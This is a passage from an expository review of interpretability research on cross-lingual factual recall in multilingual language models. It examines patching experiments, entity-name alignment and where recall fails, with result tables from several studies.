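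If a model looks facts up in English, almost all the questions it answers correctly in Turkish should be ones it also answers correctly in English. Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in the right country when asked in Arabic but not in English. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because Saudi Arabia is a good guess for an Arabic question about a man with an Arabic name, and the models may have guessed rather than recalled the fact. Better evidence would be many facts that a model knows in another language but not in English, and that it could not have guessed from the language of the question.

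In the shared-space account, retrieval itself can fail. The hidden states for a Korean question may be close to those for the English question without matching them, and the attention heads that extract "Buddhism" may then respond more weakly. Such failures should be a matter of degree, and they should be more common in languages whose hidden states are further from those of the language in which the model learned the fact. That language need not be English.

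Schut and colleagues also mention a third possibility, that a model works in a separate space for each input language. In that case, a model could recognise Thailand in a Korean question and still be unable to retrieve a fact it learned from English text. The right answer would then not appear in the middle layers in any language.

Both main accounts allow that a model can fail to convert an answer into the output language. In a model with a strong English bias, this failure would look the same under either account, with "Buddhism" in the middle layers and a wrong Korean word at the end. Finding "Buddhism" in the middle layers is evidence that the model retrieved the fact, but it doesn't show whether the retrieval happened in English.

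## Which steps of recall depend on the language of the question?

A model could use a shared space for every step of recall or only for some. For example, it might enrich the subject in the same way for all languages but need a separate mechanism to extract the answer in each. Fierro and colleagues (first online in 2024, then at ACL 2025) checked which of the steps that Geva and colleagues had described for English depend on the language of the question.

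They studied three multilingual models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion parameters, 42 layers) are decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, like GPT-2. The third, mT5-xl (3.7 billion parameters), is an encoder-decoder model with 24 layers in each part. The encoder processes the whole prompt, with a marker in place of the missing answer. The decoder then generates the answer, using information it gets from the encoder through cross-attention.

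The questions came from mParaRel, a multilingual set of facts with several phrasings for each relation. The researchers tried every phrasing and kept a fact if at least one of them produced exactly the right answer. The number of facts that remained varied greatly:

| Language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 1,380 | 1,913 | 1,192 |
| Vietnamese | 1,646 | 779 | 993 |
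| Turkish | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
| Russian | 830 | 1,680 | 683 |
| Ukrainian | 213 | 1,244 | 456 |
| Korean | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Japanese | 6 | 42 | 358 |
| Hebrew | 13 | 107 | 565 |
| Persian | 7 | 31 | 406 |
| Arabic | 811 | 1,790 | 488 |

Some of the low numbers have simple explanations. Hebrew and Persian were not among the training languages of XGLM or EuroLLM, and XGLM also lacked Ukrainian. Decoder-only models can complete only prompts that end with the object, which rules out many phrasings in languages such as Japanese and Korean, where the verb comes last. But XGLM answered only 6 of the 1,790 remaining Japanese questions correctly. The researchers set aside Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for both models, and Korean for XGLM, although these languages reappear in some of their patching results.

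### What carries over from English

Fierro and colleagues first used causal tracing, hiding the subject with noise and then restoring parts of the computation. EuroLLM and mT5 have an early site like the one in GPT-2, where restoring the MLP blocks at the subject's last token recovers much of the answer's score. In mT5, this site spans all the encoder layers. The subject's first token also matters almost as much as the last, which is unsurprising because each position in an encoder can draw on the whole name.

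Causal tracing finds no early site in XGLM, even for English questions. XGLM still recalls well over a thousand English facts, so either recall does not require an early site or causal tracing fails to detect it in this model. Either way, the difference is between models, not languages. Within each model, the traces looked much the same in every language, and Schut and colleagues also found this in their own work. All three models had a late site just before the final layers, where attention and MLP blocks both mattered, whereas in GPT-2 only attention did.

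In the attention knockout experiments, blocking the last position's access to the subject did the most damage in the later layers of all three models, as in GPT-2. But the other words in the prompt mattered throughout, with their influence peaking in the early layers of XGLM and in both the early and late layers of EuroLLM and mT5. These results therefore do not establish the order that Geva and colleagues inferred for English, in which information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

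Knockout also cannot separate the relation from the output language, because the same words carry both. In "La religión principal de Tailandia es", the words "La religión principal" specify what the question is about and also show that the answer should be in Spanish. If knocking out these words at a late layer changes the answer, the cause could be the loss of either kind of information.

The clearest difference between English and the other languages appeared at extraction. Like Geva and colleagues, the researchers counted an extraction event whenever the logit lens ranked the model's eventual answer first in a block's update to the last position. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP blocks produced many of these events. Some might have repeated an answer that attention had already extracted, so the researchers also counted only the MLP events with no earlier attention extraction. For most languages,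 the MLP blocks still did much of the extraction, but in English, attention dominated, as it does in GPT-2. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, with peaks at layers 19 and 22.

This result has another possible reading because the test looks for the answer in the output language. Suppose that attention copies a language-neutral form of "Buddhism" to the last position and an MLP block then turns it into "budismo". The lens would show the extraction happening in the MLP block. In English, where the neutral form may already be close to the English word, it would show the extraction happening in attention. The extra work of the MLP blocks could therefore be converting the answer into the output language rather than retrieving it, and Fierro and colleagues' extraction rates cannot distinguish the two.

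### Copying an English hidden state into another language

The researchers used activation patching to find out when the output language enters the computation, copying the last token's hidden state from an English run into a second run, one layer at a time. The patch left all other positions unchanged, so later layers could still attend to the second run's own subject.

One pair of prompts isn't enough to determine what the hidden state contains, because different contents can lead to the same output. Fierro and colleagues therefore used three kinds of pair. The table illustrates them with questions about Thailand and Italy, and gives the expected output for each possible content of the English state.

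| English source prompt | Destination prompt | Nothing relevant yet | Relation only | Relation and language | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main religion in Italy is | The capital of Thailand is | Bangkok | Buddhism | Buddhism | Catholicism |
| The main religion in Italy is | La religión principal de Tailandia es | budismo | budismo | Buddhism | Catholicism |
| The main religion in Thailand is | La capital de Tailandia es | Bangkok | budismo | Buddhism | Buddhism |

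When both prompts were in English, patches from the middle layers made the model answer the source prompt's question about the destination prompt's subject (e.g. "Buddhism"). Patches from later layers transferred the source prompt's answer (e.g. "Catholicism"). The change came at the layers where extraction events peaked. If the last position had held the answer in some hidden form before then, earlier patches would have transferred it.

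When the two prompts shared a relation but differed in language and subject, the model often gave the right answer for the destination prompt's subject, but in English. EuroLLM did this for 34 per cent of the Spanish pairs, 66 per cent of the Arabic and 76 per cent of the Korean, and XGLM for 26, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. The reverse error, giving the English prompt's answer in the destination language ("catolicismo"), stayed below 9 per cent for every language in all three models. So information about English reached the last token before the answer did, and this effect appeared in the layers just before extraction.

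Prompt pairs with the same subject but different relations make it possible to separate the effect of the relation from that of the language. EuroLLM answered the English prompt's question in the destination language (for example, "budismo") for 42 per cent of the Spanish pairs, 62 per cent of the Russian and 71 per cent of the Korean. The figures for XGLM were 18, 65 and 41 per cent. So at some layers, the last token held the relation from the English prompt but not yet the instruction to answer in English.

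When the subjects differed, the English state rarely produced "catolicismo". It should have done so if it already contained the answer in a language-neutral form, so this is evidence against that explanation for "budismo" when both prompts are about Thailand.

The evidence is weaker in some languages than the percentages suggest. Vietnamese was XGLM's best language after English, yet only 9 per cent of its same-subject pairs showed the relation without the language. XGLM had only 35 such pairs for Ukrainian, of which six showed the relation without the language and six showed the opposite. Counting pairs can also make a small sample look large. XGLM's 962 same-relation pairs for Hebrew drew on only 13 Hebrew facts, so each fact must have appeared about 74 times on average.

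In mT5, the relation and the output language reached the last token in nearly the same layers (15 to 21 and 15 to 19, respectively), and the same-subject pairs rarely separated them. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because the mT5 decoder receives the same final encoder output at every layer, so it does not need to collect information in stages. In a decoder-only model, the hidden states of earlier tokens change from layer to layer, so the model can learn to use each kind of information from the layer where it is clearest.

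### The last token as a function

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the last token comes to hold a function, which the model then applies to the subject. They borrow the term "function vector", which originally meant something more specific. As Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, explain, researchers build such a vector by adding up the average outputs of a few attention heads over many examples of a task. Adding the vector to a hidden state then pushes the model to perform that task. Fierro and colleagues use the term for the last token's whole hidden state, because it triggers the same operation on whatever subject the destination prompt contains. In the decoder-only models, the function forms in two stages before the model applies it:

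$$f_{\text{religion}} \;\rightarrow\; f_{\text{religion, English}} \;\rightarrow\; f_{\text{religion, English}}(\text{Thailand}) = \text{Buddhism}$$

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on English prompts that isolated the relation at the final token and transplanted it between prompts. Fierro and colleagues found that a function built from an English prompt also works on a subject named in Spanish or Korean. They infer that the model represents subjects and relations in largely the same way across languages, and that only extraction depends on the output language.

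When both prompts asked for the same relation, patching from the English prompt into the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM mostly did little harm, and for some languages it made the correct answer more probable. This suggests that, for those languages, the English prompt supplied a clearer version of the relation than the model had built from the original prompt. The language of the question can therefore affect relation propagation even when the model answers correctly.

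The source prompt was always in English, so the results do not show whether a function built from a Korean prompt would work on an English subject.

### Does translation work in the opposite order?

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran a similar patching experiment on word translation and concluded that the model determines the output language first. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word. In one pair of prompts, Llama 2 7B translated the German word for "book" into Italian in the source run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the destination run. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the source run to the destination run at each layer, across 200 such pairs.

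Patches up to layer 11 did not change the model's output, the Chinese word for "lemon". Patches from layer 12 to about layer 16 made it write "limone", Italian for "lemon", and later patches made it write "libro", Italian for "book". The output language had therefore reached the last token about four layers before the concept. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where the two seem to overlap more.

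They also tested whether the concept is tied to the language in which the prompt names it. This time they patched the last token of the word that the model had to translate, replacing its hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. When the replacement started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". Next they replaced these states with an average over five source prompts that named the book in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the states had mixed concept and language inseparably, the average should have been a blur. Instead, it made the right Chinese word more probable. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come merely from having more examples. (*When Meanings Meet*, a 2026 study, applies this kind of patching to models during training.)

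This agrees with Fierro and colleagues' finding that subjects look much the same across languages. However, the translation study used names of simple, picturable things, which a model may handle more uniformly across languages than the name of a minor athlete.

Fierro and colleagues find that the relation comes first and the language second, while Dumas and colleagues find that the language comes first and the concept second. Both teams note that these orders seem to conflict. To reconcile them, Fierro and colleagues propose that the last token holds a function in both cases. In a factual question the function is something like "give the main religion, in Spanish", and in a translation prompt it is "translate into Italian". The concept in the translation experiment then corresponds to the content that the function acts on, not to the relation.

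The results support this where the two experiments can be compared. Fierro and colleagues' same-relation pairs have the same design as the translation pairs, with the task fixed and the language and content varied. The two studies agree on whether the language or the content arrives first. "Buddhism" in place of "budismo" corresponds to "limone" in place of the Chinese word for "lemon", and the reverse combination was rare in both studies.

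The translation experiment doesn't show whether the model settles on translating before it settles on a target language, because both of its prompts asked for a translation. Dumas and colleagues also tried source prompts that paired random words in random languages and so contained no task. Copying the activation at the last token of these prompts into the translation run did no harm up to layer 11. This gives no sign that the model settles on translating first, but it doesn't rule that out, since later layers could have read the task from the examples again.

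Other studies show that a model can represent a translation task separately from the output language. Laiyk and colleagues built function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector also raised the rank of correct translations in other languages. For the English word "password", for instance, a vector made the Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech words more probable in Llama-3.2-3B. Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same across translation directions, depending on the model. The measure of rank is generous, because it counts a rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place as a large gain.

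Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division when models translate whole sentences. They corrupted the example translations in two ways, by writing them in a mixture of languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language, and looked for the attention heads that repaired each kind of damage. In Gemma 3 12B, the two sets of heads barely overlapped. Combining the heads that preserve meaning from one translation direction with the heads for the output language from another also reduced quality little, except for Wolof, a language in which the model performs poorly.

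So the parts are separable, as the reconciliation requires, but neither study shows which comes first. A direct test would be to patch activations between prompts that differ in both task and language, for instance from a prompt for an Italian translation to a prompt for a Chinese synonym.

The model may settle the word order of its output before the language of the words. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched activations from an English-to-Dutch prompt about a red chair into an English-to-French prompt about a green car. French puts the noun before this adjective and Dutch puts it after, so the next word should be "voiture" (car) for the French prompt and "rode" (red) for the Dutch one. In Llama 3 8B, patching at layer 14 changed the output to "verte", the French word for green in the position Dutch would put it. From layer 17 the output was "groene", the Dutch word for green,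 and from layer 19 it was "rode". Word order changed before language, and language before content, in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although the effect on word order alone was modest. If word order counts as part of the language, the output language in this example starts to change at layer 14 instead of layer 17.

### Is English a special case?

The order in which language and content appear may also depend on the source run's language. In Gemma 3 4B, English appears just before content, as the push towards English at layer 16 suggested. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But outside English and a few large Latin-script languages, most outputs switched language only at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma, well after content began to matter at layer 17.

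If factual recall works the same way, it matters that Fierro and colleagues used English as their only source language. Their finding that the relation arrives before the language should hold for other languages too, since English is the language that arrives earliest. But their finding that the language arrives before the answer might not hold, because the answer to a Korean question could reach the last token in a language-neutral form and become Korean only several layers later. A general push towards English could also have produced some of the English answers in their experiment, even if the model had not read the output language from the prompt. Dumas and colleagues' use of Italian does not remove the doubt, because Italian is also a large Latin-script language.

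The evidence for a late switch is weaker than the evidence for the early one. Patching moved 68 to 94 per cent of outputs into English, but only 44 per cent from Khmer into Chinese and 8 per cent from Ukrainian into Russian. Qian and Scherrer point out that positions other than the last token may carry the missing information. Their prompts also supplied the content to translate, and XGLM and EuroLLM may default to English less strongly than the models they tested. Patching factual questions from Korean or Arabic source prompts would test for a late switch more directly.

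### What correct answers leave out

Fierro and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly. For XGLM, this excluded about two thirds of the Spanish questions and 95 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. Their results therefore describe successful recall, and are not enough on their own to identify where recall fails.

This selection may also make recall look more uniform than it is. Suppose that XGLM answers a Ukrainian question correctly only when it has linked the subject's name to the same representation as the English name. The analysis would then exclude every fact without this link, leaving only subjects that an English function can use. The finding that subjects are largely independent of language would hold for the sample but not for most Ukrainian questions.

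The same method could be used to study failures by inserting a state into a run that gives a wrong answer. For example, if a model incorrectly answers a Korean question about Thailand's religion, researchers could replace the last token's state with the one from an English question about Italy's religion, taken before the model has extracted an answer. If the output becomes "Buddhism", the Korean name must have given the model enough information about Thailand, and the error must come from the relation, the output language or how the model combined them with the subject. If the output is still wrong, the error more likely comes from the subject's hidden state.

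## Does the failure begin when the subject's name is recognised?

When a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Japanese, the failure may start at the subject's name. If the model does not link タイ to "Thailand", every later step works on the wrong input, even if the model processes the rest of the question correctly. This is most likely when the name is in an unfamiliar script or the tokenizer splits it into many pieces.

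The hypothesis fits what is known about recall in English, which relies heavily on an early site at the subject's last token. In some cases, access to an entity seems to depend on a single neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. For 99 per cent of 200 popular entities, the best candidate was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model lost most of its ability to recall facts about him, but its recall for Donald Trump hardly changed. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the result was similar for "Paris" in other languages.

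So a foreign name can reach the same entry point as the English one, at least if the entity is famous. It is less clear how often an obscure name fails to. The effects were also weaker in the six other models Yona and colleagues examined.

Long names may also be a problem because the last token's hidden state may not contain the whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), models had to write out three-token names from that state alone, and the best result was 19 per cent exact matches. The state may still identify the subject when the name can't be reconstructed from it, so this is only weak evidence that long names are harder to recognise.

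### Translating names as a test of recognition

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models give consistent answers across languages when they can match entities' names between those languages. They used 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, three each from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The first three families were trained on highly multilingual data, and OLMo mainly on English. The models answered questions about 2,619 facts from KLAR in 17 languages, and the researchers computed the overlap of correct answers for each of the 136 language pairs.

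In the entity alignment test, the models translated the subject and object of every fact. Each prompt gave three example translations, such as フランス to "France", followed by a new name to translate, such as イギリス ("United Kingdom"). The alignment score for a pair of languages was the average accuracy in the two directions.

Alignment and consistency were closely related in all 12 models. Across the 136 pairs, consistency had a correlation above 0.7 with subject alignment and above 0.5 with object alignment. Liu and colleagues suggest that subjects matter more because the subject is always in the prompt and anchors the prediction.

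General skill in a language could produce much of this correlation. A model that is weak in Hebrew will translate Hebrew names and answer Hebrew questions badly, which lowers both scores in all 16 pairs that include Hebrew. The alignment score also mixes two abilities, since translating a Hebrew name into English tests whether the model recognises it, while translating an English name into Hebrew also tests whether the model can write it. Writing the name is closer to output-language conversion.

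The researchers then looked at individual facts, counting each one once for every pair of languages, which gave 356,184 cases. They called a case aligned if the model translated the subject or the object correctly in at least one direction. In every model, fewer than 10 per cent of the non-aligned cases had correct answers in both languages.

How much this means depends on the model. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in both languages in 53 per cent of all cases, so a rate below 10 per cent is a large drop. OLMo 2 1B did so in only 12 per cent of all cases, so its drop may be small. Liu and colleagues also report that over 99 per cent of consistent cases in the Gemma and Qwen models were aligned, but for Gemma 3 12B this is expected, because over 99 per cent of all its cases were aligned.

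### How many failures could misalignment explain?

That non-aligned facts usually fail does not mean that most failures involve non-aligned facts. Liu and colleagues give the number of cases of each kind, and from these we can work out the largest share of inconsistent cases that could be non-aligned:

| Model | Inconsistent cases | Non-aligned cases | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 127,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
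| Llama 3.1 8B | 142,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 171,000 | 6,000 | 4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 231,000 | 21,000 | 9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 269,000 | 41,000 | 15% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 314,000 | 145,000 | 46% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, at least 140,000 of the 142,000 inconsistent cases count as aligned. By this measure, a complete failure to match entities explains almost none of the inconsistency in the larger multilingual models, though it could explain a good deal in small models trained mainly on English. Liu and colleagues call alignment a prerequisite or bottleneck for consistency. "Prerequisite" fits these numbers better, because most cases in the larger models are aligned and many of them are still inconsistent. Liu and colleagues also conclude that consistency requires other abilities, such as representing the relation and retrieving the fact.

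These numbers do not rule out a failure at the subject stage, however, because a case counts as aligned if the model gets even one of four translations right. Suppose a model can't match タイ and "Thailand" in either direction and can't translate "Buddhism" into Japanese, but does translate 仏教 into English. The case counts as aligned although the model failed to recognise the subject. This may be common, since 44 per cent of the facts have a language or a continent as their object, and such words are probably easier to translate than the names of people or companies.

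Translating some names may not require recognising them. Eight of the 17 languages use the Latin alphabet, so a model can often translate a name between them by copying it. It may also be able to spell out a name from another script in Latin letters without knowing anything about the subject.

The label "inconsistent" is just as broad, because it covers every case in which the model was not right in both languages, including those in which it was wrong in both. The size of each group follows from the model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and was right in both languages in 60.4 per cent of cases. Adding the accuracies for the two languages counts the cases that were right in both twice, so

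$$\text{right in exactly one} = 0.71 + 0.71 - 2 \times 0.604 \approx 0.21$$

This is roughly 76,000 cases. In the other 66,000 or so, the model was wrong in both languages and may not have known the fact, a possibility Liu and colleagues leave outside the scope of their study.

A stricter count would include only facts that the model gets right in English and wrong in, say, Korean, and measure how often the model fails to translate the Korean subject into English. If this failure were much more common for these facts than for facts the model gets right in both languages, the subject stage would be a likely source of the errors.

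### Supplying the English name

Liu and colleagues also changed the prompts to see whether an English name would help. In one version, the English name replaced the original, so a Japanese question about the capital of フランス contained "France" instead. In the other, the English name followed the original in brackets.

In all 12 models, adding the name worked better than replacing it. Adding it raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 73 to 76 per cent and its overlap of correct answers from 0.78 to 0.83. OLMo 2 13B gained much more, with accuracy rising from 43 to 56 per cent and overlap from 0.39 to 0.55. Replacing the name raised accuracy to 75 per cent for Gemma and 54 per cent for OLMo.

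The benefit of adding the name shrank with size in the multilingual families and grew with size in OLMo. Gemma gained 7 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 3 at 12 billion, while OLMo gained 4 at 1 billion and 13 at 13 billion. The larger Gemma models probably gain less because they already recognise most of the names in these questions. The larger OLMo models have learned more facts in English but do not reliably retrieve them from a foreign name.

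Most errors remained even with the subject's English name in the prompt. Adding the name removed about 11 per cent of errors for Gemma 3 12B, 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 23 per cent for OLMo 2 13B, after subtracting the new errors it caused. The true share of recognition failures could be higher. Some of the remaining errors concern facts that the model doesn't know in any language, and a prompt in two scripts may confuse the model on questions it would otherwise get right.

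The researchers then used the logit lens to track the correct answer through the layers, in the language of the question and in six others. Either change to the prompt raised the answer's rank in all these languages, most clearly in the later layers. The researchers conclude that the English name improves the alignment of entities in the shared space. But they tracked the answer, not the subject, and any change that makes a model more likely to answer correctly should raise the answer's rank. The test therefore does not show that the model had represented the subject badly before the prompt was changed.

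### Does the English name repair recognition?

An English name in a Japanese question might help the model identify the entity the question is about. It might also trigger the recall process the model uses for English questions, even if the model had recognised the Japanese name. In that case, the original failure would have occurred in retrieval. Liu and colleagues compare their prompts to an intervention by Lu and colleagues, who strengthened recall by adding vectors to the hidden states.

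One way to separate the two explanations is to supply names in other languages. Liu and colleagues did this with Spanish and Japanese for four models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the languages of the questions:

| Model | Original prompt | English replaces | Spanish replaces | Japanese replaces | English added | Spanish added | Japanese added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
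| Llama 3.2 1B | 53 | 60 | 56 | 41 | 61 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 72 | 66 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 28 | 25 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 27 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 49 | 27 | 56 | 53 | 45 |

Adding a Spanish name helped almost as much as adding an English one, which suggests that the name does not have to be English. This is only limited evidence against the cue explanation, because many names are the same in both languages. Replacing names with Japanese ones lowered accuracy in every model. The recognition hypothesis predicts this, since for most questions the Japanese name would be harder to recognise than the original. But a Japanese name could also make the model less likely to use its English recall process. Adding the English name of an unrelated entity would be a better control, since it would supply the same cue without identifying the subject.

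Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, come closer to a controlled test. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, using questions about local facts that probably appear in only a few languages in the training text. They first compared five models statistically, controlling for question difficulty and how well each model could read the language. A model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the fact's language of origin. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the question's language was in the same family as the language of origin, or even whether it was the same language.

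In three of the models, they then forced the reasoning to begin with a sentence that gave the key entity's name in the language of origin. For an English question about a Serbian monastery, this would be the monastery's Serbian name. Compared with the same sentence without the name, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched.

This result suggests that trouble with matching names causes part of the gap between scripts. Adding the name narrowed the gap from 6.6 to 4.1 points for Qwen3-235B, but only from 5.5 to 4.4 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 7.5 to 6.5 for GLM-4.5-Air. An English cue can't easily explain the improvement, because the models reasoned in English in both conditions and the added name was usually not English. Some of the improvement may, however, come from the original name clarifying which monastery an ambiguous translated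 question means. If the model stores the fact separately in Serbian, the Serbian name may also help the model retrieve it.

### Changing only the name

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) roughly reverses the prompt tests. It keeps an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaces only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. It then uses a version of RankC to compare the model's predictions with those for the fully English sentence. The relation and the output language stay the same, so any difference must start with the name.

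The predictions changed most when the name was in a different script, both in Llama 3 and in models that fill in missing words. With Arabic and Tamil names, the subject's hidden states were about as unlike the English ones as when the researchers removed the subject. This is good evidence that an unfamiliar name can disrupt recall without any other change to the question. However, the researchers probably overstated the problem by comparing predictions over the whole vocabulary. If an Arabic name prompted the model to give the right answer in Arabic, this would count as a disagreement.

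Larger models may be better at recognising names across languages. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 70 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as what the capital of Rod Laver's country is. They kept the starting name in English whatever the language of the question, but mention that using the local name does not substantially change their results. Those results mainly concern which attention heads carry the intermediate answer (here, Australia), so they provide little evidence about how often the models fail to recognise a name.

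Training experiments also point to names and scripts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model trained further on Persian text with certain facts removed. The model could use only a small fraction of what it had learned about these facts in English, almost entirely for subjects common in English text. Even for the most common subjects, it performed poorly. The study suggests that the difference in script makes names harder to match. This would agree with Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), who found in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* that separate tokens alone can keep facts from transferring.

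### Recognising a name without using it

A wrong answer does not prove that the model failed to recognise the name. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked Qwen2.5-7B whether two names belonged to the same person. Each matching pair combined a person's usual name with an alias, such as a birth name or pseudonym. When the question was in Marathi, the model accepted 35.1 per cent of 601 matching pairs written in Latin letters, but 8.5 per cent of the same pairs in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It rejected almost all the non-matching pairs in both scripts.

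Yet the hidden states contained much of the information needed to answer correctly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on hidden states from the Latin names and tested it on those from the Devanagari names. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) was 92.5 per cent, while the model's own was 52.5 per cent, barely above chance. Adding a constant to the model's score for "yes" raised the model's balanced accuracy to 87.9 per cent, so much of the problem was that the model was biased towards answering "no".

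The classifier may have relied partly on spelling, since a program that compared only the letters and tokens of the two names did equally well. When Gopal and colleagues chose non-matching names with more similar spellings, the classifier was still right 90.8 per cent of the time, against 79.6 per cent for the program. This suggests that the hidden states contain information beyond how similar the spellings are, though not necessarily knowledge of the person.

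A factual question isn't answered with a yes or no, so the same reluctance can't explain why a model gives the wrong religion for Thailand. But the result shows that a model can have useful information about a name in an unfamiliar script and not use it.

The study also suggests that a familiar spelling matters more than the number of tokens in a name. Using the names' customary Latin spellings reliably improved the model's judgements. Automatic transliteration into Latin letters did not, even though it shortened the names from an average of 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4. Ai and colleagues likewise found that transliteration did not make predictions more consistent.

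### Recognising a name too late

A model might also recognise a name correctly, but only after the layers that could have used it. If the MLP blocks that add facts about Thailand are in the early layers, and the model doesn't identify タイ as Thailand until the middle layers, those blocks will already have run without adding the facts.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image-processing network. The researchers asked 14 models about the entity in a picture, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. They compared most of these models with the text-only models they were built on, which received the entity's name instead of the picture. The other models answered both kinds of question themselves. The researchers excluded images whose entity the model could not identify,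 but 11 of the 14 still did worse with images. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28 per cent correctly, compared with 44 per cent for its text-only counterpart, while Gemma 3 12B scored 40 per cent in both conditions.

To find out when the models recognised what was in the picture, the researchers trained classifiers to identify it from the hidden states at each layer. In three LLaVA models, which had lost a lot of accuracy, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or none, the classifiers did well at every layer. The LLaVA models also made little use of the early MLP blocks that their text-only counterparts relied on.

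The researchers then took questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not, and copied the output of early MLP blocks from the text-only models into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. So the missing early processing caused at least some of the errors.

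Nobody appears to have shown the same for languages. The experiment would be easy to adapt, and the place to insert the outputs would be clear because a Japanese question already contains a name. If late recognition causes errors, タイ should become identifiable later in questions the model gets wrong than in those it gets right. Copying the early MLP outputs from "Thailand" should then correct some of the wrong answers.

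The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. When Ai and colleagues put Arabic and Tamil names into English sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions moved closer to those for the English name from the middle layers onwards. Late recognition would produce this pattern, but they read the predictions from hidden states in layers where such readings are unreliable. Lu and colleagues found that the correct English answer starts to emerge at the last token around layer 15 and does so most often at layer 21, for prompts in English and other languages alike. This shows no sign of a long delay in recognising foreign names, but the measure includes only questions for which the right answer emerges, so it could miss delays that make recall fail.

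Reasoning models can get around late recognition of a name, because every word they write passes through all the layers from the beginning. Once such a model has written "Thailand" in its reasoning, the early layers can process the name as they would in an English question. In the image experiments, reasoning in words before answering raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28 to 37 per cent. But the models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested still did worse across scripts, even though they almost always reasoned in English. Late recognition of the name in the question therefore probably does not explain all of their errors, though for a fact learned from Serbian text, the English name may be the unfamiliar one.

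## Does the failure occur when the fact is retrieved?

Adding the subject's English name to the prompt did not fix most errors, so a model may recognise Thailand in a Japanese question but fail to retrieve its main religion. Lu and colleagues looked for such failures in the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

Their dataset contains 2,862 prompts covering 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to generate facts for ten relations, such as a country's currency, a book's original language and the instrument a musician plays. They then used it to write the prompts in all six languages, and checked the facts and translations by hand. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,877 of the 2,385 non-English prompts incorrectly.

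### Sorting the errors

Lu and colleagues first applied the logit lens to prompts that the model had completed correctly in the other five languages. At the last token position, the correct English answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 10 and was on average at the top by layer 21. The answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the last few layers.

Lu and colleagues then checked the top-ranked token at layer 21 for every error. In 407 cases (21.7 per cent), it matched the right English answer, so the model seems to have retrieved the fact and lost it afterwards. The token did not match in the other 1,470 cases (78.3 per cent), which they attribute to a failure of recall.

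They also give the counts for later and earlier layers, from which we can work out how far the split depends on the choice of layer:

| Layer | Wrong answers with the right English answer on top | Correct answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 45% |
| 21 | 22% | 24% |
| 22 | 25% | 20% |
| 25 | 25% | 30% |
| 26 | 51% | 45% |

The split is fairly stable from layer 21 to layer 25, but at layer 26 half of the errors have the right English answer on top. The lens can also miss a successful retrieval. As the last column shows, the English answer was not on top at layer 21 for about a quarter of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly. The lens may also have missed successful retrievals in some of the 1,470 supposed recall failures.

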